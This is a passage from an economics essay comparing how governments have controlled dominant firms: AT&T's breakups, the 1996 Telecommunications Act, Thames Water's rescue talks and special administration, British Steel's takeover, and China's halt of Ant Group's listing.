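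Between 1965 and 1980, the average monthly charge for a home telephone fell from $14.70 to $8.60 in 1980 dollars.

### Capture or universal service?

From the mid-1970s AT&T and many state regulators argued that this system had brought telephones to everyone. About 92 per cent of American households had one just before the breakup. In their view, the public gave up competition in return for cheap local service, paid for largely by businesses and other heavy users of long distance.

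Mueller's chronology counts against much of that argument. Regulators moved large sums from long-distance to local service only after 1965, when by his estimate 80 per cent of households already had telephones. Lines and exchanges had reached nearly every settled area by 1920, during or just after the years of competition. By then 39 per cent of farms had a telephone, compared with 30 per cent of all households, and in Iowa the figure was 86 per cent. Seven western European countries, taken together, had fewer telephones per person in 1961 than the United States had in 1920.

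It is less certain how much of this the competition caused. Only 9 per cent of farms in Georgia had a telephone in 1920. Across the states, the independents' share of telephones accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in farm telephones, while the value of farms accounted for 29 per cent. The later subsidy may have mattered most to the fifth of households that still had no telephone in 1965, which were probably among the poorest.

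Pai, who later became FCC chairman, called the deal "a wolf in sheep's clothing" and an example of regulatory capture in his speech on the centenary of Kingsbury's letter. He argued that the territory swaps preserved the independent companies without preserving competition between them and Bell. Access to Bell's long-distance lines also gave the independents less reason to build their own. He concluded that regulators should be suspicious when a company offers them a commitment.

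However, many customers wanted a single system. In 1917, 63 per cent of voters in Kentucky chose to exempt telephone companies from the state's ban on mergers. In Buffalo, subscribers were already moving to the larger network, even though the smaller one had installed automatic switching and campaigned on its lower rates. Federal and state officials could have blocked the mergers under existing antitrust law, but Mueller found that organised groups seldom asked them to.

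The regulators' treatment of small newcomers fits Pai's account better. In 1912 Ohio's commission stopped a company from serving the village of New Washington, although the company offered lower rates and had the village government's support. Capture therefore explains the form of the bargain better than it explains the demand for one. The public wanted a connected network, and regulators let AT&T provide it by merging with its rivals instead of pushing harder for the companies to connect their networks.

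### The 1956 settlement

Bell's local companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, which had more than 90 per cent of the market. In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing firms. The department also wanted Bell to buy equipment through competitive bidding and license its patents for reasonable fees.

The Defense Department opposed the breakup. Bell Labs had helped develop radar during the Second World War, and Bell ran Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The department helped AT&T get the case suspended during the Korean War, and the defense secretary later told the attorney general that separating Western Electric would harm the national interest. The attorney general invited AT&T to propose concessions that would do it "no real injury". Britain had similarly needed the East India Company in 1781 to hold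 India against France.

The decree of January 1956 broadly followed AT&T's suggestions. AT&T kept Western Electric, but had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge to almost anyone and its future patents for reasonable fees. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. A congressional subcommittee concluded in 1959 that the decree was "devoid of merit" because Western Electric was still Bell's exclusive supplier.

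More than half of the patents were most useful outside telecommunications, in fields such as electronics where Bell did not sell products. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) used this to study the effects of free licensing. It measured later invention by counting citations, since a new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on. It matched 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 patents from other owners that were from the same year and technical class and had received as many citations before 1949.

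Other companies cited the two groups of patents at almost the same rate until 1954. They then began citing the Bell patents more, and over the first five years those patents received 17 per cent more citations than they otherwise would have. Start-ups and individual inventors cited them 32 per cent more, and large, older companies about 6 per cent more. Citations did not increase in telephone equipment. Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other makers' telephones, so a rival that could use Bell's patents had almost nobody to sell to.

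The close match before 1954 makes it hard to explain the jump by a general boom in electronics. Citations are a rough measure, though, because patent examiners add some of them and a trivial invention counts as much as an important one. Bell also built on its own patents somewhat less after the decree. Watzinger and colleagues argue that the fall was small because regulation allowed Bell a return on its investment whatever happened to its patents. A company without that protection might have cut its research more.

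### Rivals at the edges of the network

AT&T forbade its customers to attach other companies' devices to its lines. In 1968 the FCC ruled that customers could attach the Carterfone, which connected a two-way radio to a telephone, and other equipment that did not harm the network. AT&T then required customers who attached such equipment to rent a protective device from Bell. In the 1970s the FCC replaced that requirement with technical standards that any manufacturer could meet.

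Microwave radio did something similar for long distance, because a company could link two cities with a chain of towers instead of laying cable. In 1969 the FCC let a small company called MCI sell businesses private lines between Chicago and St Louis. In 1975 MCI also began selling ordinary dialled calls between cities. The FCC tried to stop it, but a federal court overruled the commission.

MCI rented local lines from AT&T at the normal business rate, which the subsidy kept low. In the invented example, AT&T had to collect $2.40 a month from long-distance callers to help pay for the household's line. MCI did not, so it could charge less even if it was no more efficient. AT&T argued that such competition would destroy universal service, and in 1976 it promoted a bill to protect its monopoly, but Congress did not pass the bill.

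The complaint about the subsidy was fair, but the subsidy did not require a monopoly. Regulators could make every long-distance carrier help pay for the local network, as they did after the breakup.

### The 1984 breakup

In November 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T again. It accused Bell of refusing to connect rival long-distance carriers and rival equipment to its local networks, and of steering its purchases to Western Electric. Bell was then the largest private company in the country. It had a million employees and provided more than 85 per cent of both local and long-distance service.

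The case came to trial in 1981 under William Baxter, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division. The Defense Department again wanted a settlement, as did others in the Reagan administration, but Baxter refused to give way. He believed regulation itself gave Bell a reason to exclude its rivals.

His argument starts from a commission that limits the profit on local service. The company can't raise its local prices, but if it connects MCI slowly or badly, some of MCI's customers will move to AT&T's long-distance service, where regulators control profits less tightly. A rule against such conduct works only if regulators can tell deliberate delays from real technical problems. If one company owns the local network and another sells long-distance service, the local company gains nothing by treating MCI badly.

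AT&T agreed to a settlement in January 1982 that took effect on 1 January 1984. Seven new regional companies, nicknamed the Baby Bells, took over the local networks. They had to give every long-distance carrier equal access and could not make equipment or sell long-distance service outside their local areas. AT&T kept Western Electric, Bell Labs and the long-distance business, and was free to enter other industries.

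The settlement combined a breakup with structural separation. This addressed a weakness of the Standard Oil dissolution, which had left separate companies with the same owners and their old territories. The seven regional companies also began with AT&T's shareholders, but they were AT&T's customers, and their managers could buy from other suppliers.

### What happened to innovation and prices

The regional companies soon bought a larger share of their equipment from other suppliers. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, report that the share the Bell companies bought from Western Electric fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986. The number of American companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

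One study of the breakup compares patenting before and after it in technologies where Bell had been active and in similar technologies where it had not. After the breakup, patenting by American inventors rose by 19 per cent in Bell's technologies relative to the others, with a likely range of 7 to 31 per cent, or about 1,065 extra patents a year. Bell's own companies filed about 24 per cent fewer patents than expected, but the number of their most important inventions did not fall.

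The last finding matters because many observers had feared that the breakup would ruin Bell Labs. Research spending in the industry jumped at the same time as patenting, which suggests that companies were inventing more and not just patenting more. A harder objection is that digital switching and optical fibre were transforming telephones in the early 1980s anyway, and may have raised patenting in Bell's fields more than in the comparison group. Watzinger and Schnitzer tested other explanations, including changes in patent law and regulation, and the result held. They also applied the same method to the Standard Oil dissolution and found a 15 per cent rise in oil-related patents.

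Long-distance calls became much cheaper after 1984, and AT&T lost a large share of the market to MCI, Sprint and others. But part of the fall in prices came from moving a cost to another part of the bill. The FCC reduced what long-distance carriers paid towards local networks and recovered the money through a fixed monthly charge on every line, which reached $3.50 for homes in 1989. People who made many long-distance calls gained, while those who made few could end up paying more.

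Households stayed on the network after the change, although defenders of the monopoly had warned that it would drive them off. Mueller puts the share of households with a telephone at 94 per cent in the 1990s, slightly above its level before the breakup.

### The 1996 Act

The breakup left each regional company with a local monopoly. Few rivals could afford to run a second wire to every house. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 was meant to open these markets too. It let customers keep their telephone numbers when they changed company, and it gave rivals the right to lease parts of the local network at low regulated prices. The regional companies could sell long-distance service in their own territories once they had opened their networks.

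Number portability was a success. It required some new equipment but removed a serious obstacle to switching companies, because customers could keep their numbers. Leasing worked much less well, according to *Lessons from Telecom Regulation for Tech Competition Policy* (Nuechterlein and Shelanski, 2025). Nuechterlein and Shelanski both worked at the FCC while it was writing and defending the rules. Companies argued for a decade over what they had to share and at what price, and courts repeatedly rejected the FCC's rules as too broad. Rivals could profit by reselling the old network without improving it, and the regional companies had less reason to invest in lines they would have to lease cheaply to competitors.

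Strong competition came from companies with their own networks, namely mobile operators and cable television firms. The share of American households with a landline fell from nearly 100 per cent in 1996 to about 25 per cent. Nuechterlein and Shelanski conclude that governments should rarely force companies to share their assets.

The American rules only partly tested that advice, because lawsuits kept changing them and the FCC abandoned the main one within ten years. In Britain and France, where regulators maintained similar rules for broadband, companies that leased the former monopoly's copper lines won a large share of customers in the 2000s. Leasing can evidently produce competition on an existing network, but it is a poorer way to get a new one built.

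The regional companies also used their new freedom to merge. Southwestern Bell, renamed SBC, bought two of the others in the late 1990s. In 2005 it bought AT&T itself and took its former parent's name, and the following year it bought a third regional company. Two more combined in 1997 and later became Verizon, which bought MCI in 2006. By the end of 2006 three companies owned the seven local networks, and the two largest had again combined local and long-distance service. They now had to compete with cable companies, which sold telephone service over their own wires.

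## Water companies in England and the threat of state takeover

The threat of nationalisation helped persuade AT&T to settle in 1913. England's water companies have faced a milder threat since 1989, because ministers can ask a court to put a failing company under a manager whose first duty is to keep the service running. No government has yet done this to a water company, though Thames Water, which serves 16 million people, has come closest.

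### The sale of 1989

Margaret Thatcher's government sold ten regional water and sewerage authorities in England and Wales in 1989. The authorities needed expensive new treatment works to meet European rules, and the Treasury did not want to borrow the money. The government wrote off about £5 billion of their debt, gave them roughly £1.5 billion in cash, and sold the shares for a little over £5 billion.

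Each company received a monopoly over its region's pipes and sewers, and a duty to supply and drain the region. A new regulator, Ofwat, controlled prices, while a separate public body policed pollution. A government that wanted to end a company's licence had to give 25 years' notice. This reassured investors but left ministers without the regular renewal dates that had helped Parliament deal with the East India Company.

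### How a price cap works

American commissions start from a utility's recent spending when they set prices. British regulators estimate what an efficient company will need and cap its prices in advance. The economist Stephen Littlechild devised this kind of cap for telephones in the early 1980s. Telephone prices could rise by inflation minus a percentage for expected savings. Water companies had much to build, so their prices could rise by inflation plus a percentage called K. If inflation is 3 per cent and K is 2, a £400 bill can rise to £420. Ofwat resets the caps every five years.

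A company that spends less than Ofwat expected keeps at least part of the difference until the next reset. Suppose Ofwat allows £100 million a year for running costs and the company finds a way to manage on £90 million from the first year. If it keeps the whole saving, it gains £50 million over the five-year period, and customers benefit afterwards, when Ofwat lowers the allowance. But the company could also save £10 million by postponing sewer repairs, so Ofwat sets targets for leaks, spills and service and penalises companies that miss them.

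The cap can also reward borrowing. In a hypothetical example, a company has £1 billion of capital. The regulator assumes that half is debt at 4 per cent and half is shareholders' money that should earn 8 per cent, so it allows the company £60 million a year to cover both. If the owners borrow £800 million instead, they pay £32 million in interest and keep £28 million, a 14 per cent return on their £200 million stake. But the extra debt is dangerous in a bad year, when an unexpected cost of £30 million would leave the company £2 million short after interest. If it had borrowed only half its capital, it would still have £10 million.

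Lenders ought to charge a heavily indebted company more, which would remove much of the gain from borrowing. They may not if they think the state will always step in before they lose money. A believable threat of a takeover that imposed losses on lenders would make heavy borrowing more expensive from the start.

### What the figures show

| Since privatisation | How defenders read it | How critics read it |
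|---|---|---|
| More than £200 billion of investment, after inflation | Roughly double the yearly rate of the 1980s | Customers paid for it through their bills, and much of the network is still in poor condition |
| More than £70 billion of dividends, after inflation | The normal price of shareholders' capital | Money that could have gone into sewers |
| Debt of more than £60 billion, from almost nothing | A fair way to spread the cost of works that last for decades | Close to the total of dividends, so the companies in effect borrowed to pay their owners |
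| 75 serious pollution incidents in England in 2024, up from 47 in 2023 | Beaches and drinking water are far cleaner than in 1989, and companies now monitor every storm overflow | Better monitoring reveals how much sewage the companies had been releasing |

Total figures can't settle whether water companies borrowed to invest or to pay dividends. A company that invests £100 million, pays £40 million in dividends and borrows £40 million could have borrowed for either purpose or both. It matters more whether the owners left enough of their own money in the company to absorb a bad year. Ownership alone doesn't explain pollution either. Welsh Water has had no shareholders since 2001, and it has also performed badly on pollution in recent years.

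The critics have a stronger case at Thames. Between 2006 and 2017, when a group led by the Australian bank Macquarie owned the company, Thames's debt rose from a little over £3 billion to more than £10 billion, and it paid nearly £3 billion in dividends. Macquarie points to about £11 billion of investment over the same years. That is a fair answer to the claim that the owners neglected the network, but it doesn't address the claim that they left the company with too little protection against bad years.

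### Special administration

Under special administration, the High Court appoints an administrator to run a failing water company until it can be restructured or sold. Shareholders usually lose everything and lenders may lose part of what they are owed, but the state does not have to buy the company. Mortimer (2026) explains in *Zack Polanski Attacks Labour's Water Industry Links* that only the Environment Secretary, or Ofwat with her consent, can apply for special administration, and that the company must be insolvent or in serious breach of its duties.

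Governments have used similar powers in other industries. In 2001 ministers refused more money to Railtrack, which owned the national railway network, and had it put into administration. A new non-profit company, Network Rail, took over a year later. Shareholders sued the government and lost. In 2021 the energy supplier Bulb went into special administration. The state spent billions of pounds keeping it running and recovered most of the money after a sale.

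Poor performance has proved a weak basis for putting a water company into special administration. *Reject Thames Water investors* (2026), by the House of Commons environment committee (EFRA), found that the rules on performance are so vague that ministers would risk a legal battle if they relied on them, which leaves insolvency as the only credible trigger. Thames Water could therefore stay out of special administration as long as it could keep borrowing.

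### Thames Water's crisis

In March 2024 Thames's shareholders, mostly pension and state investment funds, refused to invest a planned £500 million and called its business plan "uninvestible". That summer the credit rating agencies cut its debt to junk status, which breached its licence. Ofwat could have ordered Thames to regain its rating, which the company had no means of doing, and then gone to court. Instead, Ofwat accepted a set of promises. Good Law Project (2026), a campaigning legal group, regards this choice as the reason Thames has stayed out of formal insolvency.

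Thames was close to running out of cash by early 2025. In February the High Court approved an interim plan that postponed all its debts by two years and brought in £1.5 billion of new loans, with room for £1.5 billion more (Leech (2025), *Re Thames Water Utilities Holdings Ltd*). The new lenders would charge 9.75 per cent interest and be repaid before everyone else. Charlie Maynard, an opposition MP, argued that special administration would serve the public better, but the Court of Appeal upheld the plan in March.

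In May 2025 Ofwat fined Thames £122.7 million, its largest penalty ever, for sewage failures and improper dividends. The regulator later let the company postpone four-fifths of the payment. The American investment firm KKR, which had been preparing to buy Thames, withdrew in June. That left London & Valley Water, a consortium of Thames's lenders that includes the American hedge fund Elliott Management.

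The EFRA Committee expects Thames to incur over £900 million in penalties in five years, and each one leaves it with less money to fix what it is being fined for. The consortium, the only private buyer, asked for relief. The regulator might drive it away by collecting the fines in full, but forgiving them would show every other company that a large enough failure costs less than a small one.

In June 2026 the Environment Secretary, Emma Reynolds, told the House of Commons that she was "not convinced" by the consortium's offer and that the government was ready "for any outcome", according to TerraDaily's *UK govt opposes private rescue bid for Thames Water*. The lenders responded in July by offering the government a golden share, which would let it veto certain decisions such as a change of control. Conchie (2026), *Thames Water creditors offer government 'golden share' to fend off nationalisation*,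 describes the offer as an attempt to avoid state takeover.

| Term | Earlier offer | Offer of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New shareholders' money | £3.35 billion | £3.5 billion |
| Loss on the main class of debt | 30% | 40%, or £6.4 billion |
| Ofwat's fines | Relief sought | All outstanding fines paid, at no cost to customers |
| Government's role | No golden share | Golden share |
| Dividends | None before April 2035, unless Thames returns to the stock market first | Much the same |

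The earlier figures for new money and debt losses come from Reuters' *Thames Water's creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid* (2026) and City AM's *Thames Water could dodge fines under controversial new Ofwat deal*. The consortium called its golden share the first in the water sector, but the government held one in each company for about five years after privatisation.

The rise from 30 to 40 per cent is worth about £1.6 billion, far more than the extra £150 million of new money. Ministers' refusal probably explains part of the rise, but Thames's finances were also worsening. Its debt grew from £18.5 billion to £19.8 billion in the six months to September 2026, and its half-year profit before tax fell from £414 million to £156 million, according to EconoTimes' *Thames Water Debt Reaches £19.81 Billion as Ofwat Reviews Rescue Plan* (2026). Lenders might have accepted a bigger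 loss because of those figures alone.

Thames Water's board recommended the offer to Ofwat on 1 December. The offer includes £21.1 billion of spending by 2030, £0.6 billion above Ofwat's allowance, and depends on changes to the company's price settlement (Wraight, 2026, *Thames Water board recommends L&VW recapitalisation to Ofwat*). Ofwat has not decided. If it agrees, a public consultation and a court hearing would follow. Senior lenders have meanwhile agreed to postpone repayment of debts due in 2027 until March 2028, and a court will consider the change on 13 January 2027 (Wraight, 2026, *Thames Water signs support deal with creditors holding over £12bn*).

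### Why ministers hesitated

Andy Burnham's government, which replaced Keir Starmer's in the summer of 2026, has sounded tougher than it has acted. In August it was considering a change in insolvency law to make public control easier. In September the new Environment Secretary, Angela Eagle, told PoliticsHome (2026) that "the status quo is not an option". By November her department was calling Thames "stable" and stressing the "high bar" for special administration. *Our response to Defra's letter*, by the public ownership campaign group We Own It, quotes the department's letter and argues that shareholders would not have abandoned a stable company.

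The first worry is continuity of service. An administrator would keep supplying water, because the law makes that the main purpose of the job. Maintaining a spending programme of about £20 billion would be harder while private lenders waited to learn how much they would lose, and voters would blame ministers for burst mains during that time.

The second is the budget. The state would have to lend Thames the money that private lenders supply now, and would not get it back until the company was sold. Officials also argue that an administrator must maximise what creditors recover, so the government would have to pay a "significant price" for the company. Good Law Project's *Thames Water* (2026) replies that the Water Industry Act puts the service first and that Ofwat could make Thames insolvent by ending the 2024 arrangement. No court has tested this on a water company. A 2025 law protects the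 Treasury by letting ministers recover a shortfall from customers through their water bills.

A takeover of Thames could make borrowing more expensive for other water companies. Ofwat has allowed the industry £104 billion of spending between 2025 and 2030, much of which the companies must borrow. If a takeover led lenders to charge half a percentage point more on, say, £40 billion of new loans, customers would eventually pay another £200 million a year. The consortium has reminded ministers of the need to maintain investor confidence. Even the EFRA Committee, which wants ministers to reject the consortium's offer, asks that any emergency law cover Thames alone so that it doesn't set a precedent. But the argument that a takeover would frighten lenders has become weaker, because Thames's lenders are now offering to accept a 40 per cent loss without one.

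The Green Party suspects the delay is also due to the number of Labour figures who have worked for water companies or their lobbyists. Labour MPs deny any undue influence, and the links alone don't prove that they affected any decision. The legal and financial worries are enough to explain the delay.

The lenders also control the timing of any special administration, because they can keep Thames solvent with more loans and so deny ministers the strongest ground for it, insolvency. They did this in October 2026. The EFRA Committee had expected Thames to run out of money by the end of the year. Ministers have more power over the price of the deal, because the lenders cannot get the settlement they want without Ofwat. The threat has therefore led the lenders to offer better terms but has not made them leave.

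### British Steel

The government moved much faster in April 2025 against Jingye, the Chinese owner of British Steel. Jingye was considering closing the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, the last in Britain that make steel from raw materials. Parliament met on a Saturday and that day passed a law letting ministers direct the company. The government ordered the raw materials and kept the furnaces burning, while Jingye remained the owner.

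The government had no such power until that day, whereas special administration had been law for 36 years. The difference was how much harm a delay could do. A blast furnace that goes cold is very hard to restart, so a few weeks' delay could have ended the industry. Thames's pipes will still be there next year, so another extension looks preferable to a takeover each time the question comes up. British Steel was also smaller, and its owner wanted to stop production, while Thames's lenders want to keep the company.

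The government found it easier to take control of British Steel than to give it up. The national statistics office expected a £900 million cost to the public finances, according to City AM's *Saving British Steel leaves taxpayers with £900m bill*, and by June 2026 the government had supplied about £555 million for wages and materials. It had hoped for a private buyer, but in July 2026 it nationalised the company under a new Act. An independent evaluation will decide whether Jingye, which says it invested more than £1.2 billion, receives any compensation (ABC News' *UK nationalizes Chinese-owned British Steel to protect nation's steelmaking capacity* (2026)). The episode makes the threat of emergency control more believable in other industries, but it also gives the Treasury another reason to avoid it.

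### The Cunliffe review

In October 2024 the government asked Sir Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to review the water industry. Ministers had already ruled out nationalisation. His commission reported in July 2025 with 88 recommendations, which the law firm Slaughter and May summarises. The main one, which the government accepted at once, was to replace Ofwat with a single regulator for prices, drinking water and the environment.

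Cunliffe wanted the new body to supervise each company closely, much as bank regulators do, instead of relying on industry-wide comparisons and fines after the fact. It would be able to set minimum levels of shareholders' capital, block unsuitable owners and direct a company in trouble. These powers would deal with the borrowing problem earlier than special administration can. He also thought a failing company might need temporary relief from fines, an idea the EFRA Committee rejects as a reward for failure.

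The government published a white paper in early 2026, but in November MPs were still waiting for the bill. In *Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution reporting* (2026), the EFRA Committee warned that close supervision could lead to regulatory capture, with staff moving between the regulator and the companies. The committee also wants special administration to become a real deterrent, so its September report on Thames Water recommended clearer thresholds for poor performance and a rule that a company can be treated as insolvent sooner if it ignores an order to raise new equity.

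## Ant Group and the Chinese state, 2020 to 2026

Chinese regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, the country's biggest payments and online lending company, ten days after its founder criticised them in a speech, whereas British ministers have spent more than two years deciding what to do about Thames Water. Ant was due to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020, in the largest share sale yet attempted. McGregor (2020) put Ant's planned value at about $310 billion, more than that of any of China's four big state-owned banks.

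### Payments, savings and other people's loans

Ant grew out of Alipay, the payment service of the online retailer Alibaba. Buyers on Alibaba's marketplace, Taobao, were reluctant to pay strangers for goods they had not seen, so Alipay held their money until the goods arrived. In 2013 Alipay added Yu'e Bao, a fund that paid more interest on spare balances than banks did. Customers could also borrow through two products, Huabei and Jiebei.

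By June 2020 customers owed 2.15 trillion yuan ($332 billion) on loans that Ant had arranged, and lending brought in nearly 40 per cent of its revenue. Ant had supplied only about 2 per cent of the money, according to *What You Need to Know About Ant Group's Suspended IPO* (2021), a guide from the Chinese financial news outlet Caixin. The rest came from banks and from investors who bought packages of the loans.

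Suppose Ant arranges 10 million yuan of loans, supplies 200,000 yuan of the money, and earns a 2 per cent fee on the whole amount, or 200,000 yuan. The fee and the losses in this example are invented. If borrowers fail to repay 5 per cent, Ant loses 10,000 yuan, far less than its fee, and the banks lose 490,000. Ant could therefore profit from loans that the banks would regret. If it had to supply 30 per cent of the money, as regulators later proposed, it would lose 150,000 yuan and have much more reason to be careful.

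### Why regulators let it grow

Jack Ma, who founded both Alibaba and Ant, launched Alipay without clear legal authority and said he would go to jail for it if somebody had to. The central bank did not write rules for online payment companies until 2010, and it licensed Alipay the following year, when the service was already popular. It then tolerated Yu'e Bao for several years because the fund pressured the state banks to modernise.

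Zhang (2021), in *Agility Over Stability*, attributes this patience to how Chinese officials are promoted. Their careers depend on their superiors, and from 2018 to 2020 the government's annual reports called for a "tolerant and cautious" approach to online platforms. An official who challenged Ant would have gone against national policy. Ant also had influential shareholders, including the national pension fund, large state-owned banks and investors with ties to senior politicians. It called itself a technology company, and a few months before the listing it changed its name from Ant Financial to Ant Group.

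Attitudes had begun to change before 2020. Hundreds of websites that matched private lenders with borrowers had collapsed. One of them, Ezubao, defrauded more than 900,000 people of almost 50 billion yuan, and protests broke out in 34 cities. The central bank, which would have to rescue any bank that failed, started testing closer supervision of Ant and four other companies in 2017. It published draft rules for financial conglomerates in 2019 and final ones in September 2020, according to a timeline in the South China Morning Post. The state banks also complained that they carried the risk on Ant's loans while Ant kept much of the profit.

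### From the speech to the last fine

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2020 | Ma tells a Shanghai conference that Chinese banks have a "pawn shop" mentality, and calls the international rules on bank capital a club for the elderly |
| 31 October 2020 | A committee under Vice-Premier Liu He decides that similar financial businesses should face the same rules |
| 2 November 2020 | Four regulators summon Ma and Ant's top executives. Draft rules would make online lenders supply at least 30 per cent of joint loans |
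| 3 November 2020 | The Shanghai Stock Exchange suspends the listing |
| 26 December 2020 | The four regulators give Ant a list of changes to make |
| 10 April 2021 | The market regulator fines Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) |
| 12 April 2021 | The central bank announces Ant's restructuring plan |
| January 2023 | Ant announces that Ma will give up control, with his share of the votes falling from just over 50 per cent to about 6 |
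| July 2023 | Regulators fine Ant and its affiliates 7.12 billion yuan ($984 million) |

Observers disagree about whether the speech caused the halt. Caixin's *What Blew Up the Ant Group IPO?* (2020) blamed the draft lending rules, because Ant made about half of its profit from online lending and would have had to tell investors what the rules would cost it. But people close to the regulators told Caixin that Ma's outburst determined when the rules came out. The speech explains the timing of the rules better than the rules themselves, since the central bank had been trying to bring Ant under control for three years. The halt also exposed poor coordination within the government. The securities regulator had hurried the listing through, hoping to boost a new Shanghai market for technology shares, while the central bank was tightening the rules on the same company.

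In December the regulators told Ant to return to its "origins in payment services" (People's Bank of China, *PBC Deputy Governor Pan Gongsheng Answers Press Questions on Regulatory Talks*). The April 2021 plan, translated in Caixin's *PBOC Q&A* (2021), required Ant to put all its financial businesses under a holding company that the central bank would supervise, with enough capital to absorb losses. Ant also had to disconnect Alipay from Huabei and Jiebei, so that credit was no longer built into the payment service. It had to shrink Yu'e Bao, get a licence for its credit-scoring business and collect only the personal data it needed.

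This separation was much milder than the 1984 Bell breakup, because Ant could keep both the payment network and the lending business. Ant moved its lending into a newly licensed consumer finance company. Yicai Global's *Ant Restructures Alipay to Speed Up Agentic Commerce Layout* reports that in September 2026 Ant put Alipay and its credit-scoring service into a single business group.

Alibaba's fine was for a different offence. Since 2015 it had pressed merchants to sell only on its own platforms, a policy critics called "choose one from two". It monitored merchants and ranked those who also sold elsewhere lower in its search results. The regulator fined it 4 per cent of its 2019 sales in China and ordered it to stop. Alibaba's executives said neither the fine nor the order would do much harm to the business, according to Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba*.

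### The tools

Licences gave regulators their most direct power over Ant. Fortune's *China tells Ant it can't go public until capital shortfall is fixed* (2020) reported that Ant's lending units had to add capital and reapply for permission to lend nationwide. The holding company and the credit-scoring business needed licences too, so Ant could not refuse the terms and carry on.

Regulators can also summon a company's executives to a meeting and tell them what to change, without bringing a charge or getting a court order. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cited such a meeting, held on 2 November, as one reason Ant "may no longer meet the conditions" for listing. Three days after the market regulator fined Alibaba, it and two other agencies summoned 34 technology companies and gave them a month to correct similar conduct. All 34 publicly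 promised to comply.

The state also owns small stakes with special rights in some internet companies, mostly those that carry news and video. Typically a state-backed investor buys about 1 per cent of an important subsidiary and gets a seat on its board. In 2021 one such investor took 1 per cent of a main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and named one of its three directors. Another took 1 per cent of an Alibaba media subsidiary in January 2023. A board seat gives the state broader rights than the golden share on offer at Thames Water, because a director can take part in all of a board's business. At Ant, a company controlled by the city of Hangzhou instead bought 10 per cent of the consumer finance business when that business needed new capital.

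The Communist Party coordinated the agencies. Its leadership, the Politburo, made preventing the "disorderly" expansion of capital a priority in December 2020, and the central bank's account of its talks with Ant began with that decision. Officials in every agency answer to the Party for their promotions, so ministries that normally compete for territory all moved in the same direction. (The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes officials steering China's AI developers through similar channels.)

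### Why nobody slowed them down

Ant was in a weak position. Its customers and licences were in China, so it could not leave, and it was especially exposed in the days before its planned listing, when any doubt about the rules could stop the share sale. The state also had good alternatives to Ant, since banks already supplied most of the money for its loans and Tencent's WeChat Pay offered another way to pay. Regulators never had to run Alipay themselves, and they told Ant to keep its services working normally throughout.

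A Chinese company can challenge a regulator in court, but Zhang finds that few do, because a lawsuit is costly and the agency will still supervise the company afterwards. Alibaba gave up its right to a defence and a hearing, and the regulator issued its decision four days after presenting the charges. Alibaba had 60 days to appeal the antitrust fine but accepted it the next day, according to JURIST's *China fines Alibaba $2.75 billion in nation's largest antitrust penalty* (2021). American railways, by contrast, spent nearly twenty years after 1887 weakening their regulator in the courts.

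The legislature did not hold up the agencies either, because in 2020 they relied on rules they could write themselves. China's 2018 e-commerce law had taken five years and four rounds of review, and technology companies had used that time to lobby for weaker duties. Lobbying still had some effect, and the final antitrust guidelines for platforms, issued in February 2021, dropped several provisions that would have made cases easier to prove.

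Pekingnology's *Detailed breakdown of PBoC deputy governor's Q&A on Ant Group* called the demands on Ant "too technical to be persecution". Their content supports that view, since banks elsewhere also face capital rules and limits on data use. But the procedure may still have been unfair, because Ant had no independent judge who could ask why a meeting and a draft rule were enough to stop a share sale that regulators had approved weeks earlier.

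Users also lacked protection. Zhang describes the Chinese public as "partially mute" because censorship muffles complaints until they threaten to become a crisis. Alibaba's rival JD.com had complained about "choose one from two" since 2015, but the antitrust regulator opened no formal case for five years. Ant's critics also accused it of enticing students into debt. The state moved quickly in November 2020, but merchants and borrowers had waited years for the leadership to decide to act.

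### What it cost

In July 2023 Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, a quarter of the valuation planned in 2020. The two fines came to less than $4 billion, so the new rules and the lost listing did far more damage than the fines. Some of the lost value had depended on light regulation. The 2020 price was about 154 times Ant's yearly earnings, or 22 times the average multiple for bank shares, according to Caixin. At the average bank's multiple, the same earnings would have been worth about $14 billion.

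The best evidence on start-ups concerns the antitrust guidelines of February 2021. Rong, Sokol and colleagues, in *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, compared 41 industries in which the big platforms had been active with 127 in which they had not, using investment and company records from 2020 to 2022. After the guidelines, the monthly number of investments fell by 23 per cent and the number of new companies by 17 per cent in the first group relative to the second. Most of the drop in investments was in early-stage funding. The new companies that did appear were less similar to the big platforms.

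The method can report a fall in the exposed industries when investment has only risen elsewhere. If investments in the exposed industries had stayed at 100 a month while those in other industries rose from 100 to 129, it would report a fall of about 22 per cent. Something like this may have happened in 2021, when Chinese technology start-ups raised a record $131 billion, according to eMarketer's *China's tech startups generated a record $131B in 2021*. A Leiden University lecturer, writing for Stanford University's DigiChina project, cites that record in arguing against the term "tech crackdown", since robotics, chips and biotechnology were largely unaffected.

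Online services boomed during the pandemic in 2020, so some fall was likely afterwards. Alibaba and Tencent had also been among the biggest investors in Chinese start-ups, and regulators were now penalising them for acquisitions they had not reported. Part of the fall may therefore come from the platforms themselves investing less, which a regulator worried about their reach might count as a success. But the study does not support the hope that restraining the platforms would quickly bring in new competitors. Its results also fit Levy and Spiller's finding, from telephone regulation, that investors want some restraint on arbitrary decisions by officials.

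These figures don't include the benefits. Merchants can now sell on several platforms, and Ant has less freedom to arrange risky loans at the banks' expense. The new rules may also have prevented a lending crisis, though nobody can confirm this.

### Courting private firms again

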